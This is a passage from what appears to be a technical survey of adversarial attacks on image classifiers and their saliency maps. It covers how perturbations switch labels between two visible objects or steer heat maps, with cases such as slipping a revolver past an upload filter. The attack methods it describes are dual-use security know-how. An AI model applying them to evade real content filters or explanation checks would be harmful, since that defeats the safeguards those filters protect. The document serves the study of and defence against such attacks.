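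For example, a unit with an input of −0.1 has a slope of 0. The attacker has to increase the input by slightly more than 0.1 to raise the slope to 1. A tiny increase leaves the slope at 0, so the slope's derivative is zero and doesn't indicate which way to change the input. A larger λ doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, solve this by replacing each ReLU during the attack with a smooth approximation called softplus:

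softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

The softplus's slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how abruptly. With β = 10, a unit with an input of −0.1 has a slope of 0.27, and the slope grows by about 2 per unit of input, which is large enough to guide the attack. With β = 100, the slope is 0.00005 and grows at a rate of only 0.0045. A large β therefore approximates the ReLU closely but largely brings back the original problem. Dombrowski and colleagues start with β at 10, raise it to 100 during the attack, and then test the finished image on the original ReLU network. Raising β gradually improved their results slightly but wasn't necessary.

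Zhang and colleagues smooth the slope of the ReLU when they compute derivatives. In their tests this worked much better than the plain ReLU slope or a sigmoid. They say the plain slope does poorly because the second derivatives of a class's probability are all zero in a ReLU network. That is true of the logit but not of the probability, because softmax adds some curvature. But when only two classes compete, this curvature multiplies the whole map by a single factor, p(cat) · p(dog), which normalising removes.

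Steering a class activation map requires only first derivatives, because the map's weights are fixed and the network's feature maps depend directly on the pixels. Grad-CAM on a network such as VGG-16 is an intermediate case, because its feature maps supply a usable gradient but its weights are themselves derivatives.

Dombrowski and colleagues also use softplus to explain why gradient maps are easy to manipulate. For two nearby images that give the predicted class the same output, they prove, under some technical conditions, that

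change in the map ≤ β · C · d

Here the maps are gradients scaled to length 1, C depends on the network's weights, and d is the length of the shortest path between the images along which the output stays constant. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, so the formula sets no limit for ReLU networks. It therefore does not rule out large changes in the map, but experiments are needed to show whether they occur. The formula covers only images with the same output, so it does not directly apply when the label changes.

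The same result suggests a remedy: drawing the map with a β of about 1, without changing the classifier. On manipulated images, this recovered the original maps. New attacks aimed at the smoothed maps matched their targets less closely.

### Four possible outcomes

An attack can change the predicted label, the saliency map, both or neither. In the dog and cat example, we have to judge whether the map changed by comparing maps for one fixed class, because the displayed map is for the predicted class and changes whenever the label does.

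The attack fails if it changes neither the label nor the saliency map. If it changes only the label, the classifier reports the cat, but the saliency maps for dog and cat stay the same. If it changes only the map, the classifier still reports the dog, but the dog map may now highlight the cat. If it changes both, the classifier reports the cat and the cat map has moved.

Most studies compare the displayed map before and after the attack. This comparison holds the class fixed only when the label stays the same, so the evidence is easier to interpret for attacks that change only the map.

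### Attacks that move only the map

Dombrowski and colleagues took random pairs of ImageNet photographs, computed a saliency map for one, and altered the other until its map matched. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog to match the map for a photograph of a cat. The network still reported the dog, but the saliency map looked like the one for the cat. Another target was a line of text saying that the explanation was manipulated.

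Their loss is the joint loss with the label term reversed in purpose, since it penalises any change in the output:

‖M(x′) − T‖² + γ · ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

In practice they multiplied the map term by 10¹¹, because a normalised map of 224 by 224 pixels has an average value of about 0.00002, and squaring the differences makes them far smaller still. A value of λ from one study therefore can't be reused in another unless the maps have the same resolution and scaling.

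The study attacked 100 images for each of six kinds of saliency map on VGG-16, using 500 to 1,500 steps. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results on three other networks were comparable. The experiments had no fixed perturbation budget, and the paper describes the changes as hardly perceptible, so the results can't be compared directly with those of attacks that have a stated ε. The study is strong evidence that an attacker can make a fine-grained map of the dog look like a map of a cat, even if the photograph contains no cat. It is weaker evidence that an attacker can move the coarse region Grad-CAM highlights, because none of the six methods was Grad-CAM or a class activation map.

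In a comparison with a budget of 4 levels, Babadi and Karimipour used X-Shift, their attack on CLIP described earlier, to move the saliency map towards "ground" in one photograph of an airplane and one of a cat. The overlap between the most highlighted cells before and after the attack was 0.23 for the airplane and 0.50 for the cat, and neither prediction changed. They also describe a 2023 "focus-shifting" attack by Huang and colleagues that redirects saliency to regions the attacker chooses while preserving the prediction, which is closer to an attack with a mask as its target.

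Both of these methods use the model's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need only the predictions and the saliency maps, and they alter the image in a single step. For a photograph of a dog, they find the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat", and take a picture that the model very confidently labels as a cat. They select the values that matter most in that picture's saliency map and blend them into the dog photograph at the same positions:

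new value = (1 − α) · dog value + α · cat value

No pixel value can change by more than about 8 levels when α = 0.03, or about 38 when α = 0.15. They present their attack as new because it doesn't need access to the model, although the black-box attack in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* had already worked on four image classifiers. Unlike that attack, theirs has no target saliency map and only tries to change the existing one.

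Pesce and colleagues measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map and compared it with the effect of Gaussian noise. The figures below use maps made with DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares the image with several baseline images, and an attack that blends in the top 10% of positive values at α = 0.03.

| Network | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack |
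|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 points |

The attack did only slightly better than noise on ResNet-18, and with only the top 1% of values, noise changed the map more. The attack clearly worked on the transformer. The noise result also matters for the fourth outcome, in which neither the label nor the map changes, because a perturbation too weak to affect the label can still alter a map of this kind by a third. Any claim that an attack moved a map therefore needs a noise baseline.

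On a photograph of a dog and a cat, this attack might switch the label by accident, because the runner-up class is the cat already in the picture and the attack adds more cat features. At α = 0.09 with the top 20% of values, the average confidence change on ResNet-18 was 5.0 points. In the invented example with 55% for the dog and 45% for the cat, a 5-point fall for the dog produces a tie. Pesce and colleagues leave multi-label classifiers to future work.

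### Attacks that move both

The earliest of these attacks changed only a small patch of the image, so the cause of the new label must lie inside the patch. This makes patches useful for testing saliency maps, because a map that doesn't highlight the patch is wrong about the cause. We can't be as confident that a map is wrong when the perturbation is spread over the whole image.

An early version of this work, *Towards Hiding Adversarial Examples from Network*, compares an ordinary patch with one also designed to stay out of the saliency map. Both made VGG-19 report "soccer ball" for a picture of a French bulldog, but Grad-CAM highlighted only the ordinary patch. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2019) reports that the effect carried over to maps made by covering parts of the image, although the attack had not targeted those maps. The paper's supplement shows a case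 where the patch remained partly visible in the map.

The supplement also shows that the map term can affect the label when the attacker has not chosen one. In four examples, the ordinary and modified patches produced different wrong labels. The classifier labeled a black grouse as a partridge with the ordinary patch and as a baseball with the modified one. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, an untargeted attack with a map term might also produce a third label instead of "cat", so an attacker who wants "cat" should set it as the target.

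ADV² makes small changes across the whole image. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four types of saliency method, including gradient maps and class activation maps, and on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis. They report that an attacker with full access can choose both the prediction and the map. In their opening illustration, ADV² changes the label but keeps the map close to the original, while an ordinary attack that changes the label leaves a map that looks nothing like the original.

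In the photograph of the dog and the cat, the original displayed map highlights the dog. If the attacker changed the label to "tiger cat" but kept that map, a viewer would notice the mismatch. The attacker therefore takes the target map from the cat's mask, so that the map moves with the label.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that such attacks work because of a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that the map explains only part of what the classifier does. In a class activation map with 49 cells, for example, the cat's logit fixes only the mean of the cells, so the other 48 degrees of freedom can vary without changing the logit. Many different maps are therefore compatible with the same label. Small pixel changes may not be able to produce a particular map, however, because the cells share most of the network that computes them.

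The gap is wider for another method they attacked, in which a second network is trained in advance to predict the map. After training, this network doesn't use the classifier, so an attacker can look for pixels that affect one network more than the other. Zhang and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one type of map rarely fooled a different type. They suggest that the gap is one possible cause of the vulnerability.

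A more recent attack, A-SAGE, targets vision transformers. Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (2026), combine three terms:

total loss = label loss + 0.4 · attention loss + 0.6 · map loss

The label loss lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of its strongest competitor. The attention loss spreads the transformer's attention weights more evenly. The map loss uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the image patches. Before the attack, Zheng and colleagues mark the patches with the highest relevance as "key". The attack then lowers the relevance of the key patches and raises that of the others.

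The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels and 12 steps per attack. Perturbations computed on one transformer, CaiT-S, always fooled that model. They also fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time and the convolutional network ResNet-50 49.7% of the time, without access to either. On the models used to compute the attacks, the similarity between the saliency maps before and after perturbation clustered around zero.

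A-SAGE could well switch the label on a photograph of a dog and a cat, because the strongest competitor to "boxer" would probably be "tiger cat". But its map loss rewards relevance on the sofa or the lawn as much as relevance on the cat. The loss also applies to the map for the original class, whereas a viewer would see the map for the new one. In one example, a model reports "eggnog" for an espresso and its heatmap falls on the white froth. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a fabricated rationale, but it may equally be a by-product of the new label, since the loss doesn't direct the map to the froth.

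The table compares the main results. Each study uses its own measure of map change.

| Attack | What moved | Models and images | Budget | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | map | VGG-16, 100 images per kind of map | none fixed | all labels unchanged |
| Pesce and colleagues | map | ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, ImageNet | about 8 levels at α = 0.03 | map changed by 38% and 72% |
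| Babadi and Karimipour | map | two CLIP models, one photograph each | 4 levels | overlap of top cells 0.23 and 0.50 |
| Zheng and colleagues | both | attack built on CaiT-S, 1,000 images | 16 levels | label changed in 79.4% of cases on ViT-B |

### Is the map term needed when the cat is in the picture?

Switching the label from dog to cat already replaces the dog's map with the cat's on the screen. An unaltered photograph in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) illustrates this. It shows an ice-cream sundae, and the model gives "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce" comparable confidence. The paper's method looks for the smallest set of pixels the model needs to recognise a given class. For "ice cream" it selects the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and for "chocolate sauce" the brown drizzle over the top. An attack that only swapped the two labels would move the displayed region from the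 scoop to the drizzle, so the attacker would appear to have steered the map.

If the cat map already matches the target, D is zero and the map term has no effect at the start. The term is useful only if the cat map begins in the wrong place or the label attack disturbs it.

The first condition probably holds for many photographs, since the evidence for a class often doesn't match the object's outline. In these cases, switching the label shows the existing saliency map, including its faults, and only the map term can correct them.

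There is some evidence for the second condition. Babadi and Karimipour ran four ordinary label attacks on the same photographs of an airplane and a cat. All four changed the prediction and also moved the map, with an overlap between 0.15 and 0.20 for the airplane and between 0.06 and 0.38 for the cat. Each overlap is lower than the corresponding one for X-Shift, so the label attacks moved the maps further. This doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that prediction attacks fail to reproduce X-Shift's effect, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they don't steer the map to a chosen place. The label attacks had a budget of 128 levels, 32 times as large as X-Shift's, so the damage would be easy to see. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about a label switch that needs a fraction of one level.

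*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) found smaller-scale changes on CIFAR-10, where attacks aimed only at the label altered the maps for words such as "body" and "sky". In one example, attention to the sky increased and the label changed incorrectly to "bird". In *Grad-CAM*'s airliner experiment, by contrast, the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" stayed on the two animals after the label changed.

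The kind of map may explain why these results differ. A gradient map can change a lot when the pixels change slightly, as the noise baseline of Pesce and colleagues suggests, while a coarse grid such as Grad-CAM's averages over many pixels. An attacker may therefore need the map term just to keep a gradient-based cat map on the cat during the switch, but the term may make little difference with Grad-CAM unless the map was poorly placed from the start.

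The attacker's budget probably has room for the extra term. In the invented example from earlier, switching the label takes about 0.034 of a level, so a budget of 4 levels leaves over 99% of the allowed change for the map. An attack on "airliner" has to use more of the budget on the label. A smaller margin therefore leaves more freedom to change the map, although the two terms do not simply divide the budget, because changing a pixel affects both.

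### An experiment that would settle the question

Removing the map term shows what it contributes. Two recent studies include this ablation, but neither shows what the term contributes in a label switch.

Zheng and colleagues removed terms from A-SAGE and measured how often the new perturbations fooled other models. With only the label loss, the perturbations fooled transformers 76.0% of the time on average and convolutional networks 30.6% of the time. Adding the map loss raised these rates to 80.0% and 36.9%, so it helped the label attack transfer. With all three terms, the rates were 83.0% and 39.9%. The 83.0% average apparently includes the model that the attack was built on, which it fooled every time. The average for the other seven transformers is 80.6%. The ablation results don't include how far the map moved without the map loss.

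Babadi and Karimipour measured how far their attack moved the saliency map, with lower overlap meaning a larger movement. The overlap was 0.79 for the full attack, 0.82 with only the map loss, and 0.72 with only the prediction terms. The prediction terms therefore moved the map most, although Babadi and Karimipour describe their effect as minimal. The "prediction" version also kept a term that pulls every cell of the map towards the target phrase, so it did not test the label loss alone. That term may explain the larger movement.

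A suitable experiment would use photographs that show two separately labelled objects, with a mask for each. It would compare these runs on every photograph:

| Run | Loss | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | where the cat map starts |
| Noise | none, random changes of size ε | how much the map moves by chance |
| Label only | −log p(cat) | what a label switch does to the map |
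| Map only | D | whether moving the map also switches the label |
| Both | −log p(cat) + λ · D | what the map term adds |

All the attacks need the same ε, number of steps and step size. They should run to the end even if the label switches early, because a label attack that stops at the first switch would change far fewer pixels than the joint attack. The researchers should choose λ on separate photographs, so that they don't pick the value that happens to give the best result on the test set.

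For each run they would record how often the label switches and the focus of the cat map on the cat, and likewise for the dog map. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on systems that control simulated robots, already uses a similar measure, the share of saliency inside a target region before and after an attack. It also measures the distance from the map's centre to the target and how widely the map spreads. These two measures would reveal changes that focus misses, such as a map that shrinks from the whole cat to its face.

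The main comparison is between the label-only run and the joint run. Suppose the cat map has an average focus of 70% on the unaltered photographs. If both attacks raise it to 72%, the map term adds nothing at that budget. If the label-only attack leaves it at 70% and the joint attack raises it to 90% while switching as many labels, the term has shifted where the map places the evidence. If the joint attack improves the map but switches fewer labels, that would mean the two goals compete. With 600 photographs, a switch rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

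If the cat map starts with a focus of 98%, no attack can improve it much. Including such photographs in an average could hide the results that matter most, so the researchers should report separately the photographs where the focus starts low. They could also run the joint attack with the dog's mask as the target for the cat map. A label switch alone would rarely put the cat map on the dog, so success with this target would show that the map term can steer the map.

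Finally, researchers should check the maps with a measure that the attack did not optimise. After attacking Grad-CAM, they could also compute integrated gradients, or cover the cat and record how much the margin changes. If Grad-CAM's focus on the cat rises by 20 points but covering the cat changes the margin as much as it did before the attack, the attack has changed the map without changing how much the classifier depends on the cat.

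## What the top prediction can be trusted to say when two labels are true

Suppose an attack on the photograph of the dog and the cat makes the classifier report "tiger cat" without visibly changing the picture. The label is true, and the map for that class highlights the cat. A viewer can still draw a false conclusion, for example that the cat is the main subject or that the picture shows nothing else of interest.

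The argument against trusting the top prediction runs as follows:

1. The image supports two labels.
2. The classifier reports only one of them.
3. A change too small to see can decide which one.
4. The reported label therefore does not show which object matters more.

### How far the argument holds

Many images support two correct labels, but one may be better than the other. People can often agree on a main object, as the annotators in Tsipras and colleagues' study did, so in some photographs switching the label replaces a better answer with a worse one.

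The classifier reports only one label, but the network computes a score for every class. The argument therefore applies only to people and programs that receive just the top prediction.

The claim about invisible changes is the least certain. The tiny budget calculated earlier depends on a narrow margin and an invented gradient. Song and colleagues' experiment supports the claim for classifiers that report several labels. But a photograph in which the dog label leads by a wide margin needs a larger change, and the experiments described so far do not measure how many photographs have narrow margins.

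The attack changes nothing visible, so the dog and the cat are each as important after it as before. If the label tracked importance, it would stay the same. Because it changes, it is a bad guide to importance in at least one of the two images, possibly the unaltered one.

The conclusion holds even without an attack, because which visible object a classifier reports depends partly on the search terms used to build its dataset. An attacker can choose which object it reports. A filter that misses one weapon in a hundred at random is a nuisance, but if an attacker can make it miss a particular weapon every time, it offers no protection against that attacker.

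On unaltered photographs, the top prediction of a good classifier is still reliable evidence that the named object is present, as Vasudevan and colleagues' results suggest. Even then, "tiger cat" is not evidence that there is no dog. On attacked images, the top prediction is not reliable evidence that the named object is present, because an attacker can also make the classifier report an absent class. A program that receives only the label cannot check the image for the object the way a person can.

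### If both labels are true, was anything misclassified?

The most serious objection is that a switch from one true label to another is not an error, so there is nothing to defend against. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue that when an image contains subjects from two classes, the choice of correct label may be arbitrary, and it may not matter if attackers control that choice as long as they cannot cause any mistake they like.

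Under the usual standard, a classifier is robust at an image if no change within the budget alters its top prediction. Relaxed top-K robustness is a weaker standard. It requires only that, for some k no larger than K, no such change alters the set of the k highest-scoring classes.

A classifier might assign logits of 12.0 to the dog, 11.8 to the cat and 0 to everything else, with a budget that lets an attacker shift the difference between any two logits by at most 1. The attacker can erase the dog's lead of 0.2 over the cat, so the classifier fails the usual test. But both labels lead every other class by at least 11.8, so they stay in the top two and the classifier passes the relaxed test with K = 2. A stricter variant, affinity robustness, also requires the set to fit inside a group of classes that someone has approved in advance. The approved groups might include {dog, cat} but not {dog,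 airliner}.

Leino and Fredrikson tested networks that abstain when they cannot guarantee robustness. Their clearest case is EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images in ten classes such as highway, river and pasture. Each image has one label, although a highway often runs through a field. A network trained for the usual standard abstained on 39% of the highway images. A network trained for the relaxed standard with K = 3 gave a guarantee for 72% of those images.

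| Standard used on EuroSAT | Correct with a guarantee | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| Highway and river may join any class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| As above, and the two crop classes may join each other | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| Any set of up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from the easier test, since a set of three classes is more likely than a single class to include the right one. But the results also show that the usual standard makes a network reject many images on which its uncertainty is reasonable.

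The objection is right that "tiger cat" is not a misclassification, but whether the switch matters depends on how someone uses the label. For a satellite image of a road through a field, an accuracy test may count "highway" and "annual crop" as equally good answers, but "highway" is more useful to someone counting roads. The relaxed guarantee covers the set of classes as a whole, so it doesn't protect a user who sees only the first one.

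### How definitions of an adversarial example count a label switch

The disagreement partly comes from the term itself. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by the researcher who coined "adversarial examples", concedes that the field has no standard definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare the new prediction with. Writing h for the classifier's answer, c for the true label, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, an attack succeeds if

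- h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the prediction has changed
- h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the prediction differs from the original image's true label (the "corrupted instance" definition)
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the prediction is wrong for the altered image (the "error region" definition)

Diochnos and colleagues point out that a changed prediction is also wrong if the original prediction was correct and the small change doesn't alter the true label. Both conditions hold for the dog and the cat, yet the definitions still disagree, because the reasoning depends on c having a single value. If the true answer is the set {dog, cat}, the prediction can change from one to the other and still be correct. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) makes the related point that under the changed-prediction definition, the new label may or may not be the true one.

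*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually can't apply the error-region definition because they have no labels for altered images. For a change of a fraction of a level, they can reuse the original photograph's labels, since the altered one contains the same animals, provided someone has labelled both animals.

When an image has two true labels but ImageNet records only one, the recorded label can determine whether a changed prediction counts as an error under the corrupted-instance definition. A switch from "boxer" to "tiger cat" is a successful attack if the recorded label is "boxer", but if it is "tiger cat", the switch counts as a correction and the attack raises the classifier's accuracy.

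Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 photographs, each containing exactly two classes, so that the classifier switches from naming one class to naming the other. If its answer matched the label on file for 600 photographs before the attack, it matches for the other 400 afterwards. Accuracy on the single labels falls only from 60% to 40%, although every answer has changed. If the scoring accepts any class present, as the relabelled versions of ImageNet allow, accuracy is 100% before and after. This scoring is fairer to classifiers on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't detect the attack. Top-2 accuracy has the same weakness if the displaced label stays in second place.

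Sun and colleagues' attack on multi-label systems exploits the same kind of weakness. When a classifier reports only one label, an attacker gets the same effect just by targeting a class that is present in the image.

| Definition of success | Boxer to tiger cat | Boxer to airliner |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction changed | counts | counts |
| It differs from the one label on file | depends on which animal the label names | counts |
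| It names nothing in the altered image | does not count | counts |
| A decision based on it changed for the worse | depends on the use | depends on the use |

The last row covers consequences as well as labels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to make a model err, and they assume that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They add that this framework may miss something important about a system's security if the attacker has an easier way to succeed without such an error. Switching the label between two visible objects is one such case. Because both labels are true, the input may not be an adversarial example under their definition, but it can still be an attack.

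A cost matrix can account for the consequences of an attack by assigning a cost to each pair of original and replacement class. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses one because the harm of an attack usually depends on which class replaces which. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a cost of zero means that an attacker has no significant reason to cause that change.

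A matrix of class pairs is still too coarse for multi-object images. It has one entry for "boxer" becoming "tiger cat", but that change is an error if the dog is alone and may be harmless if a cat sits beside it. The penalty has to depend on everything in the image. Gilmer and colleagues mention earlier work on machine learning security that allows this by giving each possible labelling of each input its own penalty.

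### An album, a filter and a scan

The three cases below are thought experiments, and their numbers are invented.

Leino and Fredrikson's objection holds for a photo album that sorts pictures into folders by top prediction. After a label switch, the photograph of the dog and the cat moves from the dog folder to the cat folder. The owner may have to look in both folders, but an attacker gains nothing. The photograph would have been missing from one of them even without an attack.

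In the second case, a website blocks any uploaded picture whose top prediction is on a list of prohibited objects. A picture shows a revolver beside a coffee mug, and the classifier scores the revolver slightly higher. An attacker perturbs the picture so that the classifier reports "coffee mug". That label is true, and it counts as correct under any scoring rule that accepts any class present in the picture, but the filter lets through a picture it was meant to block.

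How much this case matters depends on the attacker's other options. Someone who takes the photograph can put a bigger mug in front of the revolver and needs no perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about illegal streams of pay-per-view boxing, where people evade automatic detection by cropping the video or filming a television screen. The viewers want to see the match and tolerate obvious changes. They also describe someone trying to get compromising images of another person past automated filters, where the content has to stay recognisable but the change can be visible. A tiny perturbation is most useful to an attacker who needs the picture to look untouched. The attack also depends on the website's rule. If a filter checks the revolver's own score against a threshold, the attacker has to lower that score, and raising the mug's score above it is not enough.

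In the third case, a hospital program reads chest scans and queues them by top prediction. One scan shows a collapsed lung, which is urgent, and a healed fracture, which is not. The program gives the collapsed lung 55% and the fracture 45%. A small perturbation makes the fracture the top prediction. That label is correct, but the scan goes to the back of the queue.

The motive for such an attack is less obvious than for the filter. But the same harm can occur without an attacker, because an unaltered scan could just as easily have come out at 45% to 55%. Acting only on the top prediction is a bad rule for this task.

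A program can take consequences into account by choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, which is how *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) describes cost-sensitive classification. Suppose it costs 20 to report the fracture when the answer should be the collapsed lung, and 1 to make the opposite mistake. Then

expected cost of reporting "fracture" = 0.55 × 20 = 11

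expected cost of reporting "collapsed lung" = 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

The program reports the collapsed lung and would do so until the fracture became 20 times as probable as the collapsed lung. That requires the fracture's logit to be 3.0 higher, so the attacker has to move the margin by 3.2 instead of 0.2. With the gradient from the earlier example, the perturbation becomes 16 times as large, growing from 0.034 of a level to 0.54, and is still invisible.

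*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* also describes a trade-off for the attacker between lowering a classifier's accuracy and raising its costs. The scan is an extreme case because, if either finding counts as correct, the attack raises costs without lowering accuracy.

### Why looking at the result is a weak check

A reader can check the answer "tiger cat" by looking for a cat in the picture and then seeing whether the heat map lies on it. A label switch passes the first check because the cat is there. It also passes the second if the attacker has steered the heat map, which ADV² and X-Shift show is possible in other settings.

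Some invented numbers show how little the checks achieve. Suppose 1% of pictures carry a label switch with a steered map. The label names a visible object in 96% of unaltered pictures and in all switched ones. The map lies on that object in 80% of unaltered pictures and 95% of switched ones. If the two checks are independent, the probability that a picture is altered, given that it passed both, is

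(0.01 × 1 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.80) = 1.2%

Passing both checks has made an attack slightly more likely, because the attacker optimised for the checks and ordinary pictures did not.

Schneider and Apruzzese (2022), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, expect that a very surprising wrong label will make a human checker suspect an attack. Sun and colleagues expect that when a single-label classifier gets its label wrong, the victim may just blame a poor model. Switching the prediction from one true label to the other avoids both reactions because the reported label is still correct.

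A person who looks at the whole picture will see the dog or the revolver, but many systems use the label to decide whether, or how soon, anyone looks. Nobody reviews the pictures that the filter lets through, and the radiologist may reach the scan too late.

### What user studies of saliency maps have found

Even when a prediction is false, people have trouble telling this from a saliency map. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction's explanation without the class name and judged whether the prediction was correct. Some saw Grad-CAM maps, while others saw maps from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image patches and picks the class with the highest total.

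| Images and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Bird species, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Bird species, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions in all four studies. They believed correct predictions more often, so the maps carried some information, but with BagNet on ImageNet the difference was under two percentage points.

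In another task, participants saw maps for four classes and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they chose correctly 51.2% of the time when the classifier had been right and 30.0% when it had been wrong. Guessing would give 25%.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the model had predicted. For BagNet, participants only had to find the map with the most total evidence, as in the earlier 7 by 7 example. On birds, they identified the predicted class 50.4% of the time when the prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. A viewer who sees the dog map and the cat map side by side may therefore be unable to tell which class scored higher.

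It is less clear whether people trust a prediction more when its map sits neatly on the object. Participants did slightly worse on ImageNet when Kim and colleagues showed them the correct class names, and one suggested reason is that the names led people to favour maps that locate the object well. But for Grad-CAM, participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well its map located the object. An attacker who moves the map onto the cat may therefore gain little extra trust, and the main benefit would be removing a reason for a careful viewer to question the prediction.

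These studies used ordinary mistakes, hid the class names and recruited people with little knowledge of machine learning. Experts might be better at detecting false predictions, but when an attack switches the top prediction from one true label to another, neither prediction is false. Even someone who could detect every false prediction would accept the new label.

A later study, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the photograph of the dog and the cat because each of its 50 images contained at least two objects. The researchers showed 200 people heat maps for these images and asked which class the model was focusing on. Participants could choose either of two objects in the image or "none of them". The maps came from models that match images with text, and some were for things not in the picture. The question tests whether people can identify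 the class a map belongs to, not whether they can detect an attack or a wrong prediction.

The study is also relevant because of the fault that Bilgiç and colleagues set out to correct. In models of this kind, a map for "sheep" can highlight a horse or a dog in a picture that contains no sheep. They explain this with the vectors that represent the class names. If the vectors for A and B both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, and if the map depends linearly on the vector, then

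map for B = cos θ · (map for A) + a remainder specific to B

The average cos θ across all pairs of ImageNet class names was 0.59, so a good part of one object's map also appears in the map for another class, unless the remainder cancels it. For these models, a map that highlights an animal is therefore weak evidence even that the named animal is there. Bilgiç and colleagues remove the directions that a class shares with related concepts before drawing the map. With the resulting maps, participants identified the right class more often and reported more confidence and trust.

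*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines how a saliency map's characteristics and visual design affect whether people judge that it captures a given object. An attacker with a target map wants people to judge that it does. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated how far a map made them trust a classification, but such ratings cannot show whether the trust is justified.

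Showing people more of the output helps in some cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's top two answers for 122 items on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. With a minimal label switch, the second answer would be the dog, so a viewer would see both animals' names but would still have to know which one matters for the decision.

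### What confidence means with two true labels

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 55% of the predictions it makes with 55% confidence should be correct. When an image has two true labels, whether the classifier is calibrated depends on what counts as correct.

Imagine 100 photographs that each show a boxer and a tiger cat, and suppose that the label on file is "boxer" for 55 of them and "tiger cat" for 45. A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart gives the dog the same probability p in each. If it gives the other classes nothing, its average cross-entropy loss is

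−0.55 · log p − 0.45 · log(1 − p)

The average training loss is lowest when the classifier gives the dog a probability of 0.55, so training pushes it towards that value. The classifier is then perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels. But every photograph contains a dog, so 55% is far too low as the probability that a dog is present. The number estimates how often an annotator would label a similar picture "boxer".

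Few users are likely to read it that way. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, even in simpler settings, numerical confidence does not reliably help people judge when to rely on a model and can make them rely on it too much.

The percentage is even less informative under attack, because the attacker can choose it. In the earlier example, the cat's logit has to lead by 4.6 for the cat to get 99%. The margin therefore has to move by 4.8 in total, which takes about 0.8 of a level. An attacker who thinks 99% would look suspicious in a picture with a large dog can stop at 55%. The output then has the same two percentages as the original, with the labels swapped.

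A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs can still be fooled this way, because calibration is an average over pictures like those used to measure it, and the attacker submits a picture chosen to be an exception. A common way to improve calibration is to divide all the logits by the same constant. This can lower a confidence of 99% to 80%, but it keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier still reports the cat.

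## Outputs and defences that make a label switch harder or visible

The simplest remedy for a label switch is to let the classifier report both animals. Others keep the single label and either try to make the switch require a larger perturbation or protect the saliency map.

### Outputs that can name both objects

A multi-label classifier scores each class separately, so reversing the order of the dog's and the cat's scores doesn't change the labels it reports. To hide the dog, an attacker has to push the dog's score below the reporting threshold. In Song and colleagues' experiments, removing "person" this way took a perturbation about 11 times as large as reordering the classes. Even that perturbation was under two brightness levels by their measure, so separate scores make the attack harder, but it still needs only a small change to the image.

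Whether separate scores help also depends on the training labels. In the earlier example, 55 of the 100 photographs of a boxer and a tiger cat are labelled "boxer" and 45 "tiger cat". If training treats every class except the labelled one as absent, the loss is lowest when the dog scores 55% and the cat 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier reports only the dog, and an attacker can make it report only the cat by lowering the dog's logit and raising the cat's by just over 0.2 each. To work as a defence, separate scores therefore need training labels that list both animals, or a lower threshold.

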